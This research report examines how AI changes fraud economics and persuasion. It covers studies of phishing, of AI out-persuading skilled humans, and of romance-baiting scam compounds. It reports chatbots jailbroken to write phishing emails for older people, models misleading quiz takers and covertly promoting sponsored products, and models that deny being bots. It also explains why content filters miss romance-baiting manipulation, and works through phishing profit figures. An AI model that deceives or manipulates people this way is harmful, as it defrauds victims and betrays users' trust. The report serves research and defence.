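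Results also vary between workplaces. In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary phishing, malicious QR codes and AI-written emails on employees of three organisations. According to Czybik and colleagues, click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and AI emails sometimes did better than traditional ones. Because the same kind of email can get a 3% click rate in one organisation and 30% in another, an AI rate from one study can't be meaningfully compared with a human rate from another.

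Nearly all of these people were students or employees, but in 2025 Heiding and the news agency Reuters tested phishing emails on 108 older American volunteers. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that about 11% clicked. Reporters had produced several dozen emails with five chatbots and, according to MediaPost, picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. Five of the nine got clicks: two by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. About a dozen clicks in total are too few to rank the chatbots.

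*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes what appears to be the same test and calls the 11% who clicked on a link "successfully compromised", though nobody took their money or bank details. The published accounts mention no human-written emails for comparison, so the test shows that chatbots will write phishing emails that fool some older people, but not whether a human fraudster would have fooled more.

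### What an hour of phishing earns

Even if AI does no better than an expert, it can make phishing more profitable. Heiding and colleagues estimated the increase in the same paper that reported the 2024 test. They calculated the expected income from one email by multiplying the chance that the recipient clicks, the chance that a click leads to a payment, and the size of the payment. They then subtracted the cost of the email and the wage the attacker could have earned in the same time.

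For the fully automated emails, the middle estimate works out as follows:

- **Income per email:** 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72
- **After costs of five cents:** $1.67
- **Income per hour at 60 emails:** about $100
- **After an American wage of $34.55:** about $66

An expert's email brings in $1.73, almost the same as an AI's. But each one takes the expert half an hour, so an hour's work earns $3.44 after other costs, about $31 less than the expert's wage. Nearly all of AI's advantage therefore comes from sending 60 emails in the time a person sends two.

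The click rates and the cost of running the AI come from the experiment. Nobody has published a credible figure for the chance of payment, so Heiding and colleagues borrowed figures from legitimate marketing, where the share of clicks that lead to the desired result ranges from 0.6% in real estate to 7.9% in food and drink, with a median of 2.35%. The $136 is an industry estimate of the average takings from a successful attack. They also repeated the calculation with an average world wage of $2.25 an hour, since many attackers live where pay is low. The hourly profits depend heavily on these assumptions.

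| Clicks that lead to payment | Expert, US wage | AI, US wage | Expert, world wage | AI, world wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| 2.35% | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| 7.9% | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $9.40 | $341.90 |

The AI comes out ahead in every row, but the comparison is unfair to the expert. The calculation assumes he spends half an hour on every email, yet in the experiment a single text served all 24 people in the group. If he wrote one email every half hour and sent it to 24 people, he would earn about $41 each time. After the American wage, that is a profit of about $48 an hour instead of a loss of $31. He would need a new group of similar people every half hour, so the AI keeps an advantage with mixed audiences. It may have little advantage with a university department or a trade association.

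Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool also costs $16,120, for 260 hours of work at $62 an hour. At the world wage, an attacker recovers this cost after emailing 2,832 people if 7.9% of clicks lead to payment, 9,878 people at 2.35%, and 45,860 people at 0.6%. At the American wage, the attacker would need to email about 14,700 people at 2.35% and would never break even at 0.6%. Someone who copies or buys an existing tool would need fewer targets.

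These group sizes are also based on 54% of people clicking, however many the attacker approaches. The Braunschweig experiment, with an AI click rate of 10%, suggests the rate could be much lower. At 10%, with everything else the same, the middle estimate falls from a profit of $66 an hour to a loss of $18 at the American wage. At the world wage, the attacker still makes about $14 an hour but needs roughly 69,500 targets to pay for the tool.

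The human in that experiment got 24.2% of recipients to click but needed seven minutes per email. By the same calculation, he would make about $4 an hour at the world wage. The AI would earn more than three times as much, even though the human was more than twice as good at getting clicks. This supports the argument by Brundage and colleagues that AI can make tailored attacks worthwhile even when it is less capable than people.

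These figures all leave out the work between a click and a payment, such as answering a doubtful victim or moving stolen money, so the true profits are lower. Heiding and colleagues add that profits may shrink as people adapt. They also test whether AI can detect phishing emails, which would be one form of adaptation.

### Whom it pays to approach

The work a fraudster must do after the first reply can determine whom they approach. Many fraudsters who promise a share of a hidden fortune say they are from Nigeria, even though almost everyone has heard of the Nigerian scam. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, a 2012 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, argues that the absurd story is useful because it puts most people off.

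A fraudster's first email costs almost nothing to send. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains that the main expense is dealing with people who reply, because some of them realise what is happening and drop out before paying. Herley calls them false positives, a medical-testing term for healthy people whose tests suggest illness. The fraudster wants replies only from people who will eventually pay, and a ridiculous story selects for them. Bitdefender quotes Herley's conclusion that a more believable email would attract more replies, and more people who would pay, but yield less profit.

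Suppose each victim pays €500 and a fraudster spends €20 worth of time on each person who replies. He breaks even if 4% of the people who reply pay. If an absurd email gets 50 replies and 5 payments, he makes a profit of €1,500. If a believable one gets 1,000 replies and 10 payments, he has twice as many victims but loses €15,000, because the conversations cost €20,000 and bring in €5,000.

If a language model handles the conversations for 20 cents each, the absurd email makes €2,490 and the believable one makes €4,800, so the believable one is now more profitable. The break-even point falls from 4% of replies to 0.04%. The five additional victims are people who would have dismissed the Nigerian prince email but might fall for a plausible message claiming to be from their bank. They were safe before because it cost too much to find them among the hundreds who would drop out.

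Herley wrote this long before ChatGPT, so applying it to AI is an inference from his argument. The inference fits his finding that when potential victims are rare, a fraudster can profitably attack only a small fraction of them. If AI makes conversations cheaper, that fraction rises. The old advice to look for ridiculous stories and bad spelling also becomes less useful, because fraudsters who no longer need to put people off have no reason to include them.

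The fraudster still needs bank accounts, but only for the people who pay, so the cost of accounts does not discourage him from talking to the many who won't. The quality of the conversation is a more serious limit. If most victims stop replying to the model halfway through, the believable email may bring in less money than the absurd one did when a human answered victims.

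## Persuasion in live text conversation

Cheap AI conversations help a fraudster only if they are persuasive enough. Researchers have measured how much a model can influence strangers' opinions, and what they do with small sums of money, in a few minutes of typed conversation. AI has now outperformed skilled humans at both. Its advantage in changing opinions came mainly from supplying much more information in the time available. A fraudster using AI to pose as a human colleague would have to give up much of that advantage.

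### Four experiments with skilled humans

A meta-analysis of seven older studies, from 2023 to 2025, found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average (cited in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with elite debaters, giving the humans a much better chance to win. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four preregistered experiments, fixing their main analyses before collecting the data. The experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, recruited online and paid about £12 an hour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work.

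In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The two took turns typing, usually for about 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. The persuasive effect is how many percentage points further people moved towards the persuader's side than the control group did.

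| Human persuaders | Skill and preparation | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Ordinary members of an online research panel | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | The best performers in a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 staff of a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

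The experts could research the issues in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour. They moved people by 6.9 points compared with the control group, and AI moved people almost twice as far. The debaters trailed AI by more, 6.0 points, when the researchers compared them only with the AI in their own experiment. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

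No individual human in the first two experiments did better than the AI, so these models were superhuman relative to the people tested at the narrow task of changing a stranger's view of a policy by text. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes typical professionals from "peak" persuaders, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy, and no experiment has recruited a peak persuader.

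Other researchers can rerun the statistics but can read only 24 of the conversations. The institute does not share the rest, partly because someone could use them with the results to train a more persuasive model.

### Why AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference in throughput (the amount of text produced per unit of time) explained the AI's lead, and tested the idea in two ways.

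The human debaters first received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. After coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The researchers then delayed the AI's replies by about a minute and a half and shortened them to roughly the debaters' length. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day to correct its overall average. For example, if the goal was 51 words and a model had averaged 60 in the first half of its conversations, the target for the second half became 42. With both restrictions, the AI lost 4.2 points, which put it level with the coached debaters.

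This is good evidence that throughput matters, because participants were randomly assigned to the fast or the slow AI. But speed and length changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

The researchers' explanation is that a faster persuader can make more factual claims. Full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was too small to distinguish from zero. This part of the evidence is correlational, so another factor associated with making many claims could be causing some of the effect.

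Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why more claims would persuade better. Each claim might add a little persuasive effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that suits a particular listener. People may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, whatever they say.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75% of the variation between groups, less than the total number of claims did. Participants seemed almost unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at just 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up", and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. This would help a fraudster, who can invent as many details as he likes. But someone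 about to pay an invoice has a much stronger reason to check what they read than these participants did.

Warmth does not seem to have given the human persuaders an advantage over the AI. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

The human persuaders faced some restrictions that a fraudster would not. They could not paste in prepared text, which kept them from using AI, and could not type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that these restrictions may have slowed them. A fraud gang with a file of stock answers would already have some of the AI's speed, so it would gain less from switching to AI than these results suggest.

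### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals a second time.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

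The remaining AI effect is small but probably real, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues use the follow-up to answer the objection that participants only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since the effect of merely polite answers should not last for months. The argument is reasonable, but it directly supports only the small part of the effect that lasted.

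The fading of persuasive effects matters less to a fraudster, who needs a change of mind to last only until the money has left the account, than to a political campaigner, who needs it to last until polling day.

### Steering people towards wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz to test whether a model is good at making people believe something false, which a policy debate cannot show because it has no correct answers. Participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the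 answer they argued for.

When the persuader argued for the right answer, quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time and humans 85.1% of the time. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they followed Claude 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%.

People would have gotten some of those questions wrong without a persuader, since those who worked alone answered 70.2% correctly. Misleading arguments from humans lowered the score to 62.4%, and misleading arguments from Claude lowered it to 55.1%. Claude therefore reduced accuracy by 15.1 points, about twice the 7.8-point reduction from humans.

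In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than humans had on the same kinds of question (34.7% vs. 28.2%). That comparison is weaker because the human figures came from the first experiment. DeepSeek was not measurably better than the humans at arguing for right answers.

Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Liu and colleagues point out that people already knew most of the right answers, which left a truthful persuader little room to improve their scores. The human persuaders were also ordinary online participants with a cash incentive, not practised liars. The larger lead therefore does not show that models have a special talent for deception, but the quiz does show that a model can mislead people better than motivated amateurs can, and that Claude's safety training did not stop it from trying.

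Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation for AI's success. Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and their analysis linked these words to compliance. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, however, the AI systems used fewer such words than the humans did, and controlling for them did not reduce the AI's lead. Volume might help explain both results, since Claude wrote about 70 words per question in the quiz and the humans 14. The quiz analysis supports this only weakly, because word count no longer had a statistically significant effect once the researchers controlled for the other features of the text.

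### From opinions to signatures and money

A fraudster wants people to act, and changing their opinion may not achieve that. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI tried to get them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to give a name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

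The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies, including getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act and building up from small commitments to larger ones. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their views but the least effective at getting them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

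The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing. But they compared only 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. With 15 versions, the measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the number of claims, which explains success at changing opinions so well, also explains success at getting people to act.

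Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. If fraud works similarly, AI may be better at hurrying people who already want to invest than at persuading sceptics.

The fourth experiment with skilled humans tested whether AI could also raise money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

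The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts. Donors gave about 13 pence more on average with the AI than with the canvassers, while the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher. Canvassers usually work face to face, so they could not use some of their skills in a typed conversation. When the researchers offered everyone a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave.

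AI's lead over human persuaders is much smaller when neither can converse with the audience. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and humans the other half.

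In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the human writers had academic training in behavioural science. The average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%. In the second, with 642 participants, the writers were ordinary Americans competing for a $10 prize, and the average AI post received 13.3% and the average human post 10.5%. In both experiments, the AI's lead was less than a third of a cent per post. Every post was limited to 280 characters, so the AI could not gain its lead by writing more. The small lead fits the throughput explanation, though the two sets of experiments also differ in their models, writers and sums of money. Caffier and colleagues did not test professional fundraisers.

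### What carries over to fraud

The participants in all these studies were paid volunteers, whereas a fraudster must first get strangers to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to obtain outside a paid study and that people who would never sign up may respond differently. They reply that the AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, and in people's first sessions as well as later ones. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one unusual kind of participant, but it does not show how people who ignore such messages would react.

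Getting more people to reply can matter more than being more persuasive in conversation. Suppose a fraudster contacts 10,000 people and 200 reply. If he deceives 20% of those who reply, he has 40 victims. An AI that deceives 30% would have 60. But if a better opening message doubled the number of replies, he would have 80 victims at the same 20% rate, without using AI in the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe a £1 donation as consequential but low-stakes and say that AI's persuasiveness may differ when more is at risk. The pound was a bonus from the researchers, which is easier to give away than savings. Nobody knows whether AI's lead would grow, shrink or vanish if the request were for €20,000.

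Donors can check that Save the Children is a real charity. The quiz, which involved false answers, was closer to fraud in this respect, as were two experiments in which the AI had a hidden goal.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one. Of those who talked to an AI instructed to promote sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and fewer than a quarter noticed any bias. When the AI also had to hide its intentions, the share who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7% and the share who noticed bias fell to 14.6%. The experiment included no human salesperson, and participants risked nothing worse than getting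 an unsuitable book.

The other experiment was part of the Gemini 3 Pro study by Akbulut and colleagues. Participants thought they were testing an investment platform, and the model steered them towards one of two invented funds. The model was more successful here than in the study's policy and health parts. People who talked to it were more likely than people who read information cards to change their preferred fund and to stake a small bonus on their choice.

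In the policy part of the study, explicitly instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model measurably more persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. A fraudster might therefore do better with an AI that sounds like a well-informed adviser than with one that threatens and rushes people. As with the e-books, the study did not compare the model with human persuaders.

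The persuaders in the main experiments were strangers who openly argued for a position. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's lead may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. A fraudster is usually a stranger too, but he often poses as someone familiar. He needs to convince Hanne, the clerk at the furniture importer, that he is her supplier, and he can do that without giving her 37 facts about Polish banking.

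That disguise would deprive the AI of its main advantage, because a supplier who answered every question in under a second with 300 words would look very odd. Participants rated the AI 7.5 points higher for seeming human when it was slowed to human speed, but it was then only as persuasive as a coached debater. That is still probably far better than the typical criminal, and a slowed AI can hold thousands of conversations at once. For this kind of fraud, the experiments are better evidence of expert-level persuasion at very low cost than of superhuman persuasion.

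All of these conversations took place in text, which raises the objection that humans would do better by voice or video. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that video has proved only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, and that adding skilled listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Those findings concern human speakers and political subjects, so they do not show how well an AI would handle a phone call with a suspicious accountant.

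Some commentators doubt that laboratory results carry over to the real world. Tadepalli argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible, and finds no evidence of them. Linch also thinks that AI's lead over professionals probably does not hold outside the laboratory. The lack of visible effects is a serious objection to claims about public opinion, which pollsters measure constantly, but a weaker one to claims about fraud, since a victim may never learn whether a human or a machine wrote the messages. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of its own studies, lists reported cases of people using AI for deception or propaganda, but notes that such cases do not show how effective the AI was.

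The AI's advantage may also shrink over time. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. The decline came from the questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time after they had stayed confident in a right answer despite its arguments, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Resisting a human persuader in the same way made no measurable difference to how often they later followed that person's advice. A fraud that lasts for weeks gives the target many more chances to catch a false statement than a ten-question quiz does.

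## Trust built over days and weeks: romance and investment scams

A fraud that lasts for weeks also gives the fraudster time to befriend the victim. In a romance-baiting scam, he spends most of that time on small talk about work, meals and family. According to *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a personal relationship lets criminals extract more money from a single person.

Labour has limited long scams because someone has to carry on every conversation. Suppose a fraudster spends 15 minutes a day on each target for six weeks, and one target in 20 eventually pays. Each target takes 10.5 hours, so each paying victim takes 210 hours, more than five weeks of full-time work. Fraudsters also need to write each target's language and remember what they have told each person.

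Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia got round this limit with cheap and often forced labour. They run scam compounds with offices and dormitories, where workers chat with targets all day. The United Nations migration agency warned in July 2026 that gangs had trafficked hundreds of thousands of people into online scam centres, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Criminal gangs luring hundreds of thousands of people* (2026). The gangs lure people with fake job advertisements, then lock them up, take their identity documents and use violence and debt to stop them leaving.

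Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a compound in Myanmar. He told the Associated Press that he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each target fall in love (ABC News, *Four days to make victims fall in love*, 2026). He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a month, or more than 1,600 a day, so most could only have received a few messages.

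### Contact, trust and extraction

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how compounds divide this work. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The paper divides the scam into three stages, called hook, line and sinker.

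In the contact stage, workers send casual opening messages in bulk, such as a text that seems to have reached the wrong number. They find out each target's age, job, family situation and investment experience, and drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep raising doubts. The absurd story in the Nigerian scam also screens out people who are unlikely to send money.

The trust stage takes weeks or months. The worker writes every day, pretends to share the target's interests and gradually poses as a successful investor. One survivor posed as a woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, a job that suggested financial independence and that few men would ask about in detail. If the target wants to see the person they are writing to, the compound arranges a brief video call using a stand-in or face-swapping software.

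Senior staff then take over to take the victim's money. They direct him to a fake investment platform, let him withdraw a small profit to convince him the platform is real, and press him to invest more. When he tries to withdraw a larger sum, they invent fees and technical errors until he runs out of money or gives up.

In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on contacting victims and building trust, while the other 13% handled extracting the money, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues argue that AI could take over most of the work done by the 87%, because it is text-based, follows written playbooks and ends in a handover to someone else. A syndicate could therefore automate this stage without changing the others. The 87% figure comes from a single operation, but workers elsewhere also told the researchers that senior staff always handled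 extraction.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) uses a similar scheme for scams in general: the ping (cold contact), the zing (generating emotion) and the sting (extracting money). In a quick fraud, the first message can be both the ping and the zing, for example by announcing an unpaid fine. In romance baiting, the zing lasts for weeks and requires most of the labour.

### What the workers use AI for

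Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to improve the tone of drafts, translate, and draft replies based on the chat so far. Fewer than 35% described more automated methods, such as generating varied first messages or having one worker run several chats at once with generated replies. Nobody reported a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage. The researchers found the 34 through charities and personal contacts rather than by random sampling, so their answers show that ChatGPT was common but not that every compound used it.

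*Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report for the American nonprofit C4ADS, reached similar conclusions by examining two sets of programs that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. The programs translate chats in more than 100 languages, suggest replies and help workers pass as members of a technical profession. Managers can read the chats in Chinese and receive automatic reports on each worker's behaviour. Translation gives scam operations a wider choice of both targets and workers, since recruits no longer have to know their targets' language.

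Examining the programs shows what they can do, but not how much they add to a scam compound's income. ABC News reports that buyers of the software took in tens of millions of dollars, according to an analysis of cryptocurrency payments, but they might have taken in nearly as much without it.

### A seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could handle the trust stage alone. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day chatting with each of two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Both partners followed agendas based on real scam playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the last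 day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They gave the AI higher scores than the human for overall trust (p = 0.007), emotional trust and sense of connection. The AI also scored higher for reliability and on a scale designed for online trust, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance. For the app request, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked.

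The AI had won the policy debates by producing more text, but it did not win that way here, because the researchers delayed its replies and told it to keep its messages to between 10 and 30 words. Participants praised its attention. One called it "a very good listener", and they sent it 70–80% of all their messages. Warmth had brought no advantage in the debates, so befriending someone over a week may take different skills from winning a 14-minute argument.

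The trust result is the stronger of the two. Each participant rated both partners, so a few unusually trusting people could not have produced the gap. But the trial compared one AI agent with the employees who took part, and more skilled humans might have closed the gap.

The evidence on compliance is much thinner. The percentages correspond to about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. If all four also installed the AI's app, then six people installed only the AI's, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. With any less overlap, the p-value rises above the usual 0.05 threshold. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, so some participants may have installed the AI's because they preferred that kind of app.

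Gressel and colleagues think real scammers would do better than their university staff, who had neither months of practice nor the desperation of forced labourers. But the trial gave the staff more time for each chat than a busy scammer would have, since a worker with 100 chats who spent 15 minutes on each would need a 25-hour day. Compound workers also have ChatGPT to help them, and the trial did not test whether AI alone does better than a worker with AI, which a syndicate would want to know.

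Seven days is short for a scam that can last months, though longer than Koorimannil had. A bigger difference from real life is that the researchers had asked participants to keep chatting. Even so, ten of the 32 volunteers dropped out for lack of time or interest.

Installing a free app is also very different from handing over savings. That difference matters less than it seems, because the AI would not have to get the money itself. In the compounds, a low-level worker gains the target's trust and then a senior colleague takes over. We don't know whether trust in an AI partner would survive that handover and a request for €20,000.

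Some participants suspected the AI. One asked whether it was using AI to answer, but believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. When it forgot a participant's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the participant accepted that. Asking directly offers little protection. Gressel and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five plain questions, such as whether they were bots, 20 times each, and every model kept up its human identity every time.

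After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. Guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so they must have noticed real differences. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight, which made earlier oddities look like obvious signs, but a warning beforehand might have led some participants to act on what they noticed.

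### Why filters miss friendly talk

Developers who build on a language model can add a content filter, a separate program that checks messages for harmful material. Gressel and colleagues tested three such filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of contact and trust-building. Experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. For comparison, the researchers generated equal numbers of other scams and ordinary chats. The table shows the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

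| Type of conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers found that every flag on a romance-baiting dialogue was a mistake, including those counted in the 18.8%. In one case, the filter classed an affectionate joke about the target's awkwardness as harassment. None of the filters recognised any of the manipulation. With 30 to 50 turns a day for a week, a filter that wrongly flags fewer than one message in 1,000 would produce a figure like 18.8% through false flags alone.

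The filters checked each message separately, and almost every message in a romance-baiting scam is one an honest friend might send. Suppose someone asks on Monday what you do for a living, on Wednesday how you are coping since the divorce, and on Sunday mentions that an investment has gone well. The only suspicious things are the sequence and the fact that the same person is having the same conversation with 100 others. A stricter filter would not solve this, because it would also flag real friends. Llama Guard did well on tax scams because they contain threats and demands for money, which are easier to catch. The other two filters mainly detect abuse and hateful language, so they missed every type of scam.

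The test dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, which is when a filter would have the most to detect. But in a scam compound, a human may type that request without a model's help. The test also covered only filters that developers can add, not the AI companies' own investigations of suspicious accounts. Those investigations can reveal a good deal because scammers also use chatbots for office work. For example, users in one network gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

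### Operation Date Bait

That network, which OpenAI calls Date Bait, very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. Its social media advertisements for a fake dating service led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked what kind of woman and relationship the target wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation, with some automated help.

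Once the target trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete tasks, each with a larger payment than the last. Finally the scammers invented fees to collect one big sum, then blocked him. The victim was paying for access to women rather than for an investment, so this was not strictly romance baiting, but the division of labour resembles that in the compounds Gressel and colleagues studied. Software handled the first contact, humans and AI shared the trust-building, and, according to OpenAI, humans were in charge of the payments.

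OpenAI estimates that Date Bait was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". The estimate is based mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure. Some of the text was daily reports on each target's expected value, and scammers under pressure to meet quotas have reason to exaggerate them.

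Even if the figures are right, they do not show how much the AI contributed. OpenAI attributes much of the response to the targeted advertisements, and thinks that how a scam reaches people matters regardless of how much AI the scammers use. Date Bait therefore confirms that criminals have used a chatbot on real victims, but not that it deceived them better than a human receptionist would have.

### Replacing workers or equipping them

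Most of the evidence up to late 2026 suggests that scam compounds are giving their workers AI tools. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes an early case in which a network, apparently in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to translate and write short comments. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, most scammers the company had caught were still fitting AI into old methods, mainly for translation and writing. One more ambitious group invited targets into a chat where half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing their profits. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation in one block.

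The clearest example from 2026 of a syndicate using AI alongside human workers is a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet. Its members used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate messages, advertise "chatter" jobs with free flights and meals, and keep records of workers' debts and fines, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The recruitment suggests that the network had not replaced its chatters with AI. The wider trend is similar, with the UN migration agency's caseload of trafficked scam workers growing and satellite images showing at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025.

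OpenAI sees only what happens on its own services, so these cases would not include a syndicate that ran a fully automated scam on its own computers. Still, a large shift to automation should have reduced the demand for workers, and nobody has reported a drop.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates still used trafficked workers because they were cheaper than paying for a model. Suppose a model costs 50 cents a day per target. Replacing a worker who handles 100 chats would cost $50 a day, which may well be more than a syndicate spends on a captive's food, bed and guards. If the price falls to 5 cents, the model would cost $5 a day, probably less than the captive. Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices and police raids to push syndicates to automate initial contact and then trust-building. They expect humans to keep extracting the money, because a mistake at that stage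 can waste weeks of work.

Ling Li, one of the paper's co-authors, told Ang (2025, *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes*) that AI already wrote and sent the first messages in some scam centres and might eventually take over the later steps.

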